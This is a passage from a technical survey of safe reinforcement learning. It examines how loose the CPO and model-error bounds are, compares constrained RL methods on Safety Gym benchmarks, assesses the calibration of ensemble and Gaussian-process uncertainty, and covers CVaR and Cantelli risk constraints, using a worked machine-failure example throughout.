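A worst-case bound is useful only if it is lower than the largest possible cost. When each step costs between 0 and 1, the total discounted cost is at most 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. This maximum is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Several of the published bounds are close to or above these maximums at ordinary settings.

### The bounds in numbers

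The table shows four bounds from the earlier sections, calculated with typical numbers. For CPO and RCPO, the error is how far the cost may exceed the limit after one update. For the other two, it is the gap between predicted and true cost.

| Bound | Settings | Error allowed | Largest possible cost value | Needed for an error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 | 140 | 100 | δ ≈ 5×10⁻⁷ |
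| Uniform model-error bound | γ = 0.99, ε_m = 0.01 | 99 | 100 | ε_m ≈ 0.0001 |
| Lobel and Parr | γ = 0.99, ε_m = 0.01 | 49.7 | 100 | ε_m ≈ 0.0001 |
| RCPO | γ = 0.9, four actions, δ = 0.01 | 424 | 10 | δ ≈ 6×10⁻⁸ |

These settings are moderate, since an ε of 0.1 means that the new policy's actions have an expected cost advantage of at most a tenth of the largest one-step cost in any state. If ε stays at 0.1, the operator of the half-and-half machine could change the share of fast steps by less than a tenth of a percentage point per update with a trust region of 5×10⁻⁷. Raising the share from 50% to 81% would take several hundred updates, each with a new batch of measurements.

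A model error of 0.0001 is similarly hard to achieve. For a failure probability of about 0.015, the standard error falls to that level only after about 1.5 million working steps. Lobel and Parr's bound is half the standard bound at ε_m = 0.01, but it hardly changes how accurate the model has to be for an error of 1, because the standard bound is the straight-line approximation to theirs and the two are nearly equal when the model error is small.

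The RCPO figure leaves out the search error e and the advantage term, and it assumes that M is 1, its lowest possible value. The theorem gives no finite figure for the point-mass experiment of Sun and colleagues, because L grows with the number of actions and the robot in that experiment chooses its actions from a continuous range.

### Where the slack comes from

The bounds are loose partly because they contain powers of 1/(1−γ). Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the largest possible cost value by 10, but it multiplies CPO's bound and the uniform bound by 110 and the main term of RCPO's bound by 1,000. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO's analysis, and its bound also loosens as the discount factor approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks to compensate.

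The bounds are also loose because the proofs use the worst case wherever information is missing. For the machine's first update from half-and-half running, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, CPO's formula predicts that the cost value will rise by 0.0525, and it rises by 0.0522. The prediction is off by about 0.0003, on the safe side, but the bound allows an error of 0.076.

Most of this difference, a factor of more than 100, comes from the step in the proof that limits how far the state distribution can move. The proof allows for every changed action sending the machine to a different state, but fast and slow steps lead to the same next state at least 99% of the time. Another factor of two arises because ε is a maximum over states, so the bound applies it even to the failed state, where there is no choice of action and the advantage is zero.

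An operator who knew how similar the two actions were could tighten the bound a hundredfold. But the operator would have to get that knowledge from a model of the machine, and then allow for the model's errors.

The uniform bound is loose, but improving on Lobel and Parr's version requires more information, such as which states the model confuses and how often the policy visits them.

### The case for loose bounds

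Achiam and colleagues use their bound to justify the form of CPO's update, since the fully guaranteed update would take "too-small steps in practice". The bound shows that the cost formula is accurate when the average KL divergence is small, which is a good reason to limit that divergence. They do not recommend calculating a safety margin from the bound.

The calculation above also overstates how small CPO's steps must be, because it holds ε at 0.1 while the trust region shrinks. ε shrinks too, roughly in proportion to √δ, so the bound falls roughly in proportion to δ. If ε is 0.1 at δ = 0.01, the bound reaches 1 at a δ of about 7×10⁻⁵. That permits steps about 12 times longer than the fixed-ε calculation does, but δ is still about 140 times smaller than the usual 0.01.

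This is a good defence of the algorithm, but it does not support the abstract's claim that CPO guarantees near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration. A permitted excess of 140 guarantees nothing when the cost cannot exceed 100. The defence is also weaker for RCPO, because L does not shrink with the step size.

### The methods on one machine

The methods are easier to compare on the half-and-half machine because its exact answer is known. The estimated failure probability is 0.015 and may be wrong by up to 0.005 in either direction. In the two Bayesian rows, the ends of that range are equally likely.

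The second column gives the figure each method compares with the limit of 1.4. The third gives the highest estimated failure probability the method allows. The fourth gives the reward value of the corresponding mixture of slow and fast running if the estimates are right. The last gives the mixture's cost value if the true failure probability is 0.005 higher than estimated.

| Method | Half-and-half cost figure | Highest rate accepted | Reward value | Cost if the rate is 0.005 higher |
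|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 1.189 | 0.0181 | 12.08 | 1.72 |
| Mean plus two UBE deviations | 1.352 | 0.0157 | 11.26 | 1.57 |
| Exact worst case | 1.525 | 0.0131 | 10.33 | 1.40 |
| Penalty per uncertain step | 1.586 | 0.0123 | 10.03 | 1.35 |
| Lobel and Parr's bound | 1.620 | 0.0119 | 9.90 | 1.32 |
| Uniform bound | 1.639 | 0.0117 | 9.80 | 1.30 |
| Mean plus two exact deviations | 1.875 | 0.0074 | – | – |

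The first two methods accept policies that may break the limit. The UBE row uses the recursion of Zhou and colleagues, which understates the uncertainty for this machine. With the correct standard deviation, the same Bayesian rule is the strictest in the table and rejects even slow running, whose estimated failure probability is 0.01. A Bayesian method can be stricter than a worst-case one because, when two values are equally likely, the mean plus two standard deviations is above the higher value.

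Running the machine slowly earns 9.17. If the operator knew the failure probabilities, running it fast part of the time could earn 2.91 more. Guarding against the exact worst case keeps 40% of that gain, the penalty keeps 29%, and the uniform bound keeps 22%. Most of the loss therefore comes from not knowing the probabilities rather than from using a loose bound, so more data would help more than a tighter bound. A log four times as long would roughly halve the error to 0.0025, and the exact worst-case method would then earn 11.22.

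At a discount factor of 0.99, the choice of bound matters much more. The half-and-half policy's nominal cost value is then 59.8 and its exact worst case is 66.4. The penalty gives 79.7, Lobel and Parr's bound gives 92.9, and the uniform bound gives 109.3, which is more than the machine could incur. The penalty overshoots because it counts the cost of a failure as if a working machine had no future costs. That assumption is nearly true at 0.9, but at 0.99 a working machine's future costs amount to most of a failed machine's.

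### Safety Gym

Nobody can calculate the exact worst case for robots, so researchers have to compare methods by experiment. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave them a common set of tasks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested CPO and two Lagrangian methods on 18 of these tasks in the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A point robot, a car or a four-legged robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, with hazards at two densities. They set the limit at a total cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

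The table gives averages over all 18 tasks as a fraction of the figure for unconstrained PPO. The last column covers all of training.

| Method | Final reward | Final excess over the limit | Cost per step in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO failed to meet the limit on almost every task, while the Lagrangian methods came close to meeting it but gave up at least two thirds of the reward. This contradicted the 2017 results, in which CPO enforced limits better than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors on harder tasks. They also left out the learned failure predictor that gave CPO a safety margin in 2017. They warn that they tuned the algorithms by hand and may not have found the best settings.

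Reward lost under a safety constraint can also reflect a failure to learn. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned a normalised reward of 0.00, although the same robot learned to walk well without a constraint. A robot that never learns to walk can easily stay within its cost limit. The experiment does not show how much reward the best safe policy would have earned, so we cannot tell how much of the loss came from the constraint and how much from the failure to learn.

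### CSPO and the comparisons of 2026

Belouadah and colleagues ran a larger comparison to test their algorithm, CSPO. It builds on PPO-Lagrangian and compensates for the Lagrange multiplier's slow adjustment with a correction that acts only while the predicted cost exceeds the limit.

Let g be the predicted excess and ∇g its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. On a straight-line approximation, the shortest change that brings the cost back to the limit has length g/‖∇g‖. CSPO subtracts

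(α/2) g²/‖∇g‖²

from its objective whenever g is positive, where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess it tries to remove. The gradient of this term produces a small change of policy where the cost is steep and a larger one where it is flat. Within the limit the term is zero, so it does not alter the best safe policy.

On the machine that runs fast 95% of the time, g is 0.093, and the cost value changes by 0.0065 per percentage point of fast running. The shortest correction is therefore about 14 points, which lowers the share of fast running to 81%.

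The comparison covered 12 methods on nine tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym. It used five seeds, 10 million training steps and a cost limit of 25. The table gives the final reward and cost for four methods on seven tasks. The first three tasks listed limit a robot's speed, and the others involve hazards.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
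| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,043 / 18.0 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 5,451 / 15.9 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 |
| Car, goals | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 23.1 / 28.3 |
| Car, buttons | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.65 / 34.8 |
| Point, goals | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.3 / 24.8 |
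| Point, buttons | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 6.5 / 28.9 |

CSPO's average final cost was within the limit on all nine tasks. On most of them, it earned only slightly less reward than methods that broke the limit. In the car's goal task, for example, PPO-Lagrangian earned 2% more but exceeded the limit by 1.8. On the half-cheetah task, however, CSPO earned 2,008, while FOCOPS, another first-order method, earned 2,871 and also met the limit. Belouadah and colleagues chose α separately for the two groups of tasks. A rule that adjusts α automatically controlled the cost about as well but did not consistently improve the reward.

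These results also give a rough check on CPO's bound, because Belouadah and colleagues used the discount factor and trust region from the first table. CPO's largest excess over its cost limit in these results is 8.3 per episode, in the car's button task. If costs arise evenly over 1,000 steps, the discounted excess is about 0.8, while the bound allows 140 when ε is 0.1. In these tests, CPO often exceeds its limit, but by much less than the bound allows.

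The final figures leave out violations during training. In 500-epoch runs, CSPO averaged 66 violations on the point robot's goal task, compared with 112 for PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO averaged more than 100 on five of the nine tasks. Its main advantage was that it recovered sooner, after about three epochs on the point robot's goal task compared with seven for PPO-Lagrangian. On the ant, both methods had about 122 violations, but CSPO recovered in five epochs and PPO-Lagrangian in 14.

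Other comparisons rank the methods differently. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports that second-order methods, the group that includes CPO, earn less reward on speed-limit tasks but do better at navigation. Belouadah and colleagues' results for CPO mostly show the opposite pattern.

Tuning may explain much of this disagreement. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark built for fast simulation, varied the settings of several algorithms. Their cost stayed close to the limit under most settings, but their reward depended strongly on settings unrelated to safety. On one task, lowering PPO's clipping parameter from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three constrained methods, which had been between 25 and 34, to about 81, and moved them past FOCOPS, which they had trailed. A researcher who had tried only the first setting could easily have blamed the constraint for the low reward.

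Stricter safety does not always reduce the reward much. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) measures the share of episodes that break the constraint, a harder test than average cost. Over five seeds, its algorithm, CCPO, broke the constraint in fewer than 0.5% of episodes on goal tasks with a car and with a four-legged robot, and earned close to the best reward of any method. With a racing car, however, lowering the violation rate also lowered the reward.

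### What an average over seeds can show

Averages over several seeds show whether a method usually works on a simulated task. *CRAX* measured how many seeds this takes by training every method 20 times on eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the final score extended about 90% of the mean on either side of it with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first few runs happened to agree. Five seeds are therefore enough to show that a method fails badly, but not to distinguish between methods whose rewards differ by a few per cent, as CSPO's and PPO-Lagrangian's do on the ant.

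The number of test episodes matters when a few episodes account for most of the cost. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated driving task with three seeds and two training lengths, and tested each of the six policies for 20 episodes. The average cost was 24.2, just within the limit of 25, although the averages for single policies ranged from 3.1 to 45.4. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports an average of 36.1, well over the limit, for the same method, task, seeds and training lengths but with 200 test episodes per policy. A rival method that had seemed slightly safer in the short test showed no detectable advantage in the long one.

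The same difficulty arises with the machine. The cost of a single half-and-half run has a standard deviation of 2.14, nearly twice its mean, because most runs have a low cost and a few fail early. After 120 runs, the standard error of the average is still 0.20, about the same as the gap between the true cost of 1.189 and the limit. The operator would need about 400 runs for that gap to equal two standard errors.

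Some recent studies test policies more thoroughly. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains each method with ten seeds and tests it for 10,000 episodes in total. It reports averages, the share of episodes with no violation, and the largest single violation. If 10,000 independent episodes contained no violation, the true violation rate would be below 0.03% with 95% confidence. That bound would apply only to those ten policies in that simulator, and an eleventh training run could produce a worse policy. *SB-TRPO* (2025) also reports the probability of a safe episode and sets the cost limit to zero for every method it compares.

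Most of these benchmarks train and test the policy in the same simulator, so more episodes do not help with model error. The benchmarks measure how well an algorithm copes with noisy estimates and changes in its own policy, but they show little about what happens when the real dynamics differ from the expected ones.

A few studies do change the dynamics. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* compares its algorithm with four other robust methods on small problems, including a six-state river crossing, and scores each policy under the worst model in the set. Some of the other methods earned at least as much reward but broke the limit, and only the paper's algorithm met it consistently. Even among robust methods, then, one that ignores the limit can look better on reward.

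Caution can also increase the reward once the dynamics change. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a half-cheetah under random disturbances of size 2.0, with a limit on the highest cost at any moment. During training, the paper's method earned less reward than the methods it was compared with. When the researchers tested all the policies under disturbances of size 1.5, its policy stayed within the limit and earned the most. Because the test disturbances were smaller than those in training, the result does not show how the policy would cope with larger disturbances or ones of a different kind.

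## Can a learned model report its own uncertainty?

Every safety guarantee that uses a learned model assumes that the true dynamics lie within a stated range of error. In the machine examples, the failure probability was given as 0.015, plus or minus 0.005. A robot's model predicts many quantities, and the operator needs an error range for each, including in situations that nobody has logged.

Most methods get this range from a Gaussian process or an ensemble of neural networks. The range from a Gaussian process can be proved correct, but only if the operator knows something about the function in advance. An ensemble doesn't require this knowledge, but its range comes without a proof.

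### Gaussian processes and the bound on complexity

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) sets how closely the values of the unknown function f at two inputs are related, and usually falls with the distance between them. Given some noisy observations, standard formulas supply a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the data and large far from it. A factor β then turns σ into an error range:

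|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for every x at once, with probability at least 1−δ.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend the factor

β = B + (R/√λ) √( 2 ln( det(I + K/λ) / δ ) ).

The second term allows for noise. R measures the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the fit, and K holds the kernel values between the observed inputs. B is an upper bound on the norm of f, which measures how complicated f is relative to the kernel. A single bump with the kernel's shape has a norm equal to its height, and a function with sharper features has a much larger norm. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that if B is correct, the range holds even if an adversary chose f. SOOPER's set of plausible models relies on such a bound.

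Most implementations set β to 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues tested the value 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, using 10,000 datasets for each. On average, the true function left the stated range at one or more points in 27% of the datasets, although the figure varied greatly between functions. They then ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes settings while trying to avoid unsafe ones, 10,000 times on one function. The table shows how many runs tried at least one unsafe setting.

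| Choice of β | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |
| Formula with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

The formula works well if the operator knows the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can currently derive a bound on it from ordinary engineering knowledge. Choosing a very large bound B to be safe may stop the algorithm from exploring at all. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Such a proof needs some further assumption, because two functions can agree at every observed point and still have very different norms.

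Fiedler and colleagues prefer to base safety on limits on how steeply the function can change and how large the noise can be. The Gaussian process then only guides exploration, so an error in it cannot make the algorithm unsafe. An engineer can sometimes derive such limits from physics. CoLSAFE-MDP makes a similar assumption about steepness.

### Why networks can agree and be wrong

An ensemble consists of M networks that learn the same task from different random initial weights. If f₁ to f_M are their predictions and μ is the average prediction, the usual measure of uncertainty is the disagreement

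u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖².

According to *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the idea is that the networks learn the same predictions where there are data and differ elsewhere.

How much the ensemble's members differ away from the training data depends partly on how the engineer trains them. Young works this out for linear models with more weights than data points. Training changes only the part of the weights that the data determine, and the rest keeps its random starting value. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the ensemble's variance at an input x is α²‖Px‖², where Px is the part of x that the data leave undetermined. A Bayesian who gave the weights a prior standard deviation of τ would get τ²‖Px‖², so the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². Because α is a training setting unrelated to the environment, the engineer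 can halve the reported standard deviation by halving α, without any new data.

Models in an ensemble can also make the same error because they share data. Suppose the operator has logged 100 fast steps of the machine and seen no failures, which happens 13% of the time if the true failure probability is 0.02. If each model simply predicts the observed failure rate, all of them will wrongly predict that fast running never fails. Giving each model its own random resample of the log does not help, because every resample also contains no failures.

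Ensemble members with the same architecture can also share a systematic error. In an example from *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of uncertainty estimation, the networks are all biased in the same way, so their predictions differ little and the error appears as noise in the data. The ensemble therefore understates epistemic uncertainty and overstates aleatoric uncertainty.

There is still a case for ensembles. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) divides epistemic uncertainty into a part due to the randomness of training and a part due to which data happened to be collected. In its experiments, the first part, which is the part an ensemble measures, was larger. This is reassuring where data are plentiful, but with only 100 fast steps from the machine, the second part matters most.

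Designers can also build disagreement into an ensemble. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found that the uncertainty of a ten-member ensemble collapsed in the gaps between clusters of training data. Adding a fixed random function to each member restored the uncertainty, provided that the random functions varied over a suitable distance. The designer has to choose that distance, much as with a Gaussian process's kernel.

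### Measured calibration

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the published dynamics model of a four-legged robot. The model's five networks predict the robot's motion, and a companion method uses their disagreement to penalise reward. Singh compared the predictions with 20 recorded stretches of movement. If the model is calibrated and its errors are normally distributed, 68% of the errors should be within one reported standard deviation.

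Only 16% of errors were within one reported standard deviation after one step, and 4.6% after 100 steps, or two seconds of movement. To raise the share to 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the reported standard deviation by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps. Disagreement within the ensemble was still a good indicator of which errors were larger. Its rank correlation with actual error was 0.90 at 100 steps, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

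Singh traced part of the problem to the design. The five networks have 89% of their parameters in common, and the simulation feeds their average prediction back to all of them at every step, which prevents their differences from building up. (The variance recursions in "Averaging over plausible models and measuring the spread" similarly lose persistent errors, because they assume that errors at different steps are independent.) When each network continued from its own predictions, the share within one standard deviation at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

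Fully separate networks did better still. When Singh trained new models and tested them on unseen episodes, three separate networks reached 48%, compared with 42% for five that shared their structure. Five separate networks reached 60% in a smaller test with only four stretches of movement. None of the ensembles was calibrated. The study covers one robot with one gait. Singh did not train a policy, so the study does not measure how much harm the miscalibration would do.

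The networks' own estimates of noise were even worse, because of the training loss. The code draws a sample from the predicted normal distribution and penalises its squared distance from the observed value y. The expected penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is smallest when σ is zero, however noisy the data are. CAP's penalty for the half-cheetah uses a noise estimate of this type, so anyone who copies that design should check that the training loss is a proper likelihood.

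Models that learn from camera images can fail in a less obvious way. They compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how that state changes. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a widely used model of this kind on four simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. They ran the models for 50 steps from unfamiliar states and compared the predicted body positions with those the simulator produced for the same actions.

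Disagreement among five predictors was high at first, as it should have been, but soon fell to the level seen in familiar states, while the error in body position kept growing. Berger and colleagues suggest that the simulated run drifts towards states that were common in training, where the predictors agree, although the real robot would be somewhere else. CMBPO stops a simulation when enough disagreement has accumulated, so it could let such a run continue.

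The simulations also predicted too much reward. Berger and colleagues did not measure costs, but if most of the training data come from safe behaviour, the same drift would make a dangerous run look safe.

An algorithm can still use a good ranking to choose where to collect more data or when to stop a simulation. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method that stopped simulations when its networks disagreed beat the original policy, but did worse than that policy without the stopping rule. A ranking is not enough to enforce a cost limit, because the algorithm has to compare the cost value with a fixed number. If all the error ranges are six times too narrow, the ranking is unaffected but the comparison is unreliable.

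### The search favours underestimated costs

The errors described so far could make a cost estimate too high or too low. Once an algorithm uses the estimates to choose a policy, the estimate for the chosen policy is more likely to be too low, and the effect can be large.

Suppose an operator considers twenty policies, each with a true cost value of 1.1, when the limit is 1.0. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each policy has a 15.9% chance of looking safe, so the chance that at least one does is

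1 − 0.841²⁰ ≈ 97%.

The lowest of the twenty estimates is about 0.91 on average. In practice some of the candidates would be safe, but if risky policies earn more reward, the candidate with the highest reward among those that look safe is likely to be unsafe.

A margin chosen for a single policy is therefore too small when an algorithm searches over many. To have at most a 5% chance of accepting a policy whose true cost is just over the limit, the operator needs a margin of 1.64 standard deviations for one candidate and 2.80 for twenty with independent errors. A learning algorithm considers far more than twenty policies, but their errors are not independent, because they come from the same model. If all twenty estimates shared a single error, the chance that any of them looked safe would be only 16%, but they would then all look safe together.

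Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found this bias in an algorithm that has no dynamics model. An off-policy algorithm reuses data from earlier policies, and a critic network learns to estimate the cost value from them. When the Lagrange multiplier is positive, the policy moves towards actions with a low estimated cost. Even if the critic's errors average zero, the errors of the chosen actions do not, since

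E[ min Ĉ(s, a) ] ≤ min C(s, a),

where the minimum is over actions, C is the true cost value and Ĉ its estimate. The critic then uses these low estimates as targets when it learns the values of earlier states, so the bias can accumulate.

Wu and colleagues measured the bias of the cost critic in SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian version of a standard off-policy algorithm. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average cost with the critic's estimate. On both tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy met the cost limit poorly.

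Their correction replaces the estimate with an upper confidence bound. They train several cost critics on the same data, with different initial weights, and use

mean of the critics' estimates + k × their standard deviation.

With k = 2, the confidence bound mostly turned the underestimate into an overestimate and improved safety, but it also ruled out some good policies. Wu and colleagues therefore combined a smaller margin (k = 0.5 on these two tasks) with an augmented Lagrangian, which keeps the policy from swinging back and forth across the limit. The policy then collects more data in one region, so the critics' estimates converge there and the margin shrinks. The combined method broke the limit less often during training than the confidence bound alone, even when the bound used a much larger k.

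On one task, pressing buttons among hazards, the upper bound fell below the true cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of costs in that task, which makes the cost values hard to learn. Like the models of the machine with no logged failures, the critics had too few bad outcomes to learn from. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still attributes the poor safety of most off-policy methods to bias in their cost estimates.

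### Recalibration on held-out data

If the reported ranges are too narrow, one can measure the shortfall on real data that the model has not trained on, then widen the ranges accordingly. Singh tried this on the robot model, fitting a separate multiplier for the range width at each prediction length on nine of the ten recorded episodes and testing the multipliers on the tenth. A single multiplier would not have worked, because the shortfall grows with prediction length.

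At every length, close to 68% of errors fell within one standard deviation. But at 100 steps, only 84% fell within two standard deviations, instead of the expected 95%. Errors this large, which matter most for safety, were therefore about three times as common as the corrected range implied.

Singh then repeated the exercise with new models and episodes they had never seen. Overall, 67% of the errors at 100 steps were within one standard deviation, which is almost perfect calibration. But when Singh checked individual test cases at each prediction length, only 72 of 180 were acceptably calibrated. A multiplier can be right on average and still leave the range too narrow in a particular episode. Using it for the next policy also assumes that the model's errors will be like those in the held-out data.

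### Conformal prediction and shifting data

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without assuming that errors are normally distributed or that the model is accurate. The operator sets aside n episodes and calculates a score for each, for example the largest prediction error divided by the reported standard deviation. The error range for the next episode uses the score ranked (n+1)(1−α) from the bottom, with the rank rounded up. With 19 episodes and α = 0.05, this is the highest of the 19 scores. A twentieth episode is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty, so its score exceeds the other 19 at most 5% of the time.

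The argument requires the episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A learner breaks this condition whenever it changes its policy, because the new policy produces a different distribution of episodes. In *UNIQ*, Upadhyay (2026) notes the related problem that when the model itself keeps learning, the guarantee holds at the moment of calibration but not throughout training.

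*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) widens the range at each policy update in proportion to the size of the change. The reasoning is similar to that behind CPO's penalty. The constant of proportionality describes how strongly the environment can react to a policy change, so the operator again has to know something about the dynamics.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead reweight the old data. They start from a safe policy π₀ and an optimised policy π₁ of unknown safety, and mix them as

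π(a | x) ∝ min( π₁(a | x), βπ₀(a | x) ),

where x is the situation and β limits how far the new policy can depart from the safe one. If the safe policy runs the machine fast on 10% of steps and the optimised one on 90%, β = 0.5 gives 33% and β = 1 gives 50%.

The method increases β gradually. At each value, it estimates the expected loss by weighting the safe policy's data by π/π₀ and adding one imaginary observation with the largest possible loss. It stops before this estimate exceeds the permitted level. Suppose the operator has data from the half-and-half policy itself, so all the weights are equal. The largest possible loss on a run of the machine is 9, so an average loss of 1.189 in the data meets the limit of 1.4 with at least 37 runs.

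The resulting guarantee covers the policy the method chooses, so it accounts for the selection effect. The expected loss is at most the permitted level plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one observation were replaced. The guarantee is an average over possible datasets, so an unlucky dataset can still lead to an unsafe choice. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) aims for the stricter guarantee that the risk is controlled with high probability, and it too needs a known safe fallback.

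Prinster and colleagues require a safe policy, known action probabilities, and a stable distribution of situations. The last requirement is hard for robots to meet because their actions determine the situations they meet next. One could weight whole runs instead of single actions, but then the ratios between the two policies' action probabilities multiply across steps. If the safe policy selects the fast action on 10% of steps and the candidate selects it on 50%, ten working steps reduce the effective number of runs by a factor of about 27,000.

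### Tuning the margin from observed costs

The operator can also skip calibration and adjust the safety margin until the measured cost is acceptable. CAP's controller does this automatically, and Wu and colleagues chose k by experiment. This method corrects for every source of error at once, including the selection effect, because it uses only the measured cost.

The right margin varies a good deal between tasks. In experiments that measured reward from fixed datasets, Upadhyay subtracted a multiple of the critics' standard deviation from the value estimates. A multiple of 1 reduced the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on a walking robot but from 58.1 to 13.7 on a hopping one. The results come from a single random seed, but the drop on the hopping robot is large. A margin tuned on one system may therefore be useless on another, and may stop being right for the same system once the policy changes.

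Tuning also needs many real runs when costs are rare. If the half-and-half machine has a true failure probability of 0.02, the operator would need about 1,400 runs before the excess over 1.4 equalled two standard errors, and the policy would exceed the limit throughout.

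## Does a limit on expected cost make a system safe?

Two policies can each have an expected cost of 1 per episode but carry different risks. Suppose the first incurs a cost of exactly 1 every time, while the second incurs no cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the remaining one. A CMDP with a limit of 1 allows both, even if the agent knows the dynamics perfectly and enforces the limit exactly. If a cost of 1 represents a scratch and a cost of 100 represents a serious injury, most operators would want to rule out the second policy.

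The machine has a milder form of the same problem. The half-and-half policy meets its limit of 1.4 on average, but about 24% of its runs exceed it. Some critics of expected-cost limits would keep the cost but limit its worst outcomes instead of its average. Others, mostly from control theory, would require the system never to enter certain states.

### Limiting the worst outcomes

Let G be the discounted cost of a single run, so that C(π) is the average of G. Earlier, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) was an average over the worst part of the posterior. Here it is the average of G over the worst share α of runs. With α = 0.05, the steady policy has a CVaR of 1. The other policy has a CVaR of 20, because its worst 5% of runs are the 1% that cost 100 and another 4% that cost nothing.

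A chance constraint instead requires the probability that G exceeds d to be at most α. With d = 1 and α = 0.05, it allows the second policy, whose cost exceeds 1 in only 1% of episodes. It suits cases where every breach is equally bad.

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, extended CPO to a limit on CVaR. They assume that G is normally distributed, which gives

CVaR = mean + (φ(z)/α) × standard deviation,

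where φ is the standard normal density and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. At their setting of α = 0.125, this is the mean plus 1.65 standard deviations.

The agent therefore needs the average of G² as well as the average of G. A run's cost is c + γG′, where G′ is the cost from the next step on. Squaring this gives a Bellman equation for the average square S,

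S(s) = E[ c² + 2γ c C(s′) + γ² S(s′) ],

so a network can learn S in the same way as the cost value. TRC then predicts both averages for a new policy from the old policy's data, as CPO does for one. The theorem that bounds the error has a penalty for the change of policy, which the algorithm drops, again like CPO. Part of the penalty is divided by the new policy's standard deviation, so the bound becomes useless for a policy whose cost is almost certain.

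In simulated navigation with three robots, TRC violated the constraint on 0.2% to 0.4% of steps, and CPO on 1.1% to 2.1%. Kim and Oh also transferred policies from a simulator to a real wheeled robot and ran each for ten episodes. TRC hit no obstacles and earned a reward of 12.5, while CPO hit an obstacle in four of the ten episodes and earned 3.2. WCSAC, an earlier CVaR method, also had no collisions but earned −0.6. Ten episodes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26% of episodes, at 95% confidence.

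Kim and Oh also used the normal formula to check whether the CVaR limit held, so the check relies on the method's main assumption, that costs are normally distributed. That assumption is doubtful for the wheeled robot, because a collision in training added a cost for every remaining step of the episode, and such rare, large costs are far from normally distributed.

### The Cantelli constraint

Cantelli's inequality avoids the assumption. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of G, and let k = d − μ be positive. If G is at least d, then for any u ≥ 0 the square (G − μ + u)² is at least (k + u)². The average of that square is σ² + u², and a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level. So

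Pr(G ≥ d) ≤ (σ² + u²) / (k + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/k, where it equals σ²/(σ² + k²). Requiring this to be at most α and solving for k gives

μ + √((1−α)/α) × σ ≤ d.

For α = 0.05, the multiplier is √19, or 4.36. The steady policy has σ = 0 and a figure of 1. The other policy has σ = 9.95 and a figure of 44.4, so a limit of 1 excludes it. The table compares the measures at the same α, with the machine's failure probability known to be 0.015.

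| Measure | Costs 1 every time | Costs 100 once in 100 | Half-and-half machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1.19 |
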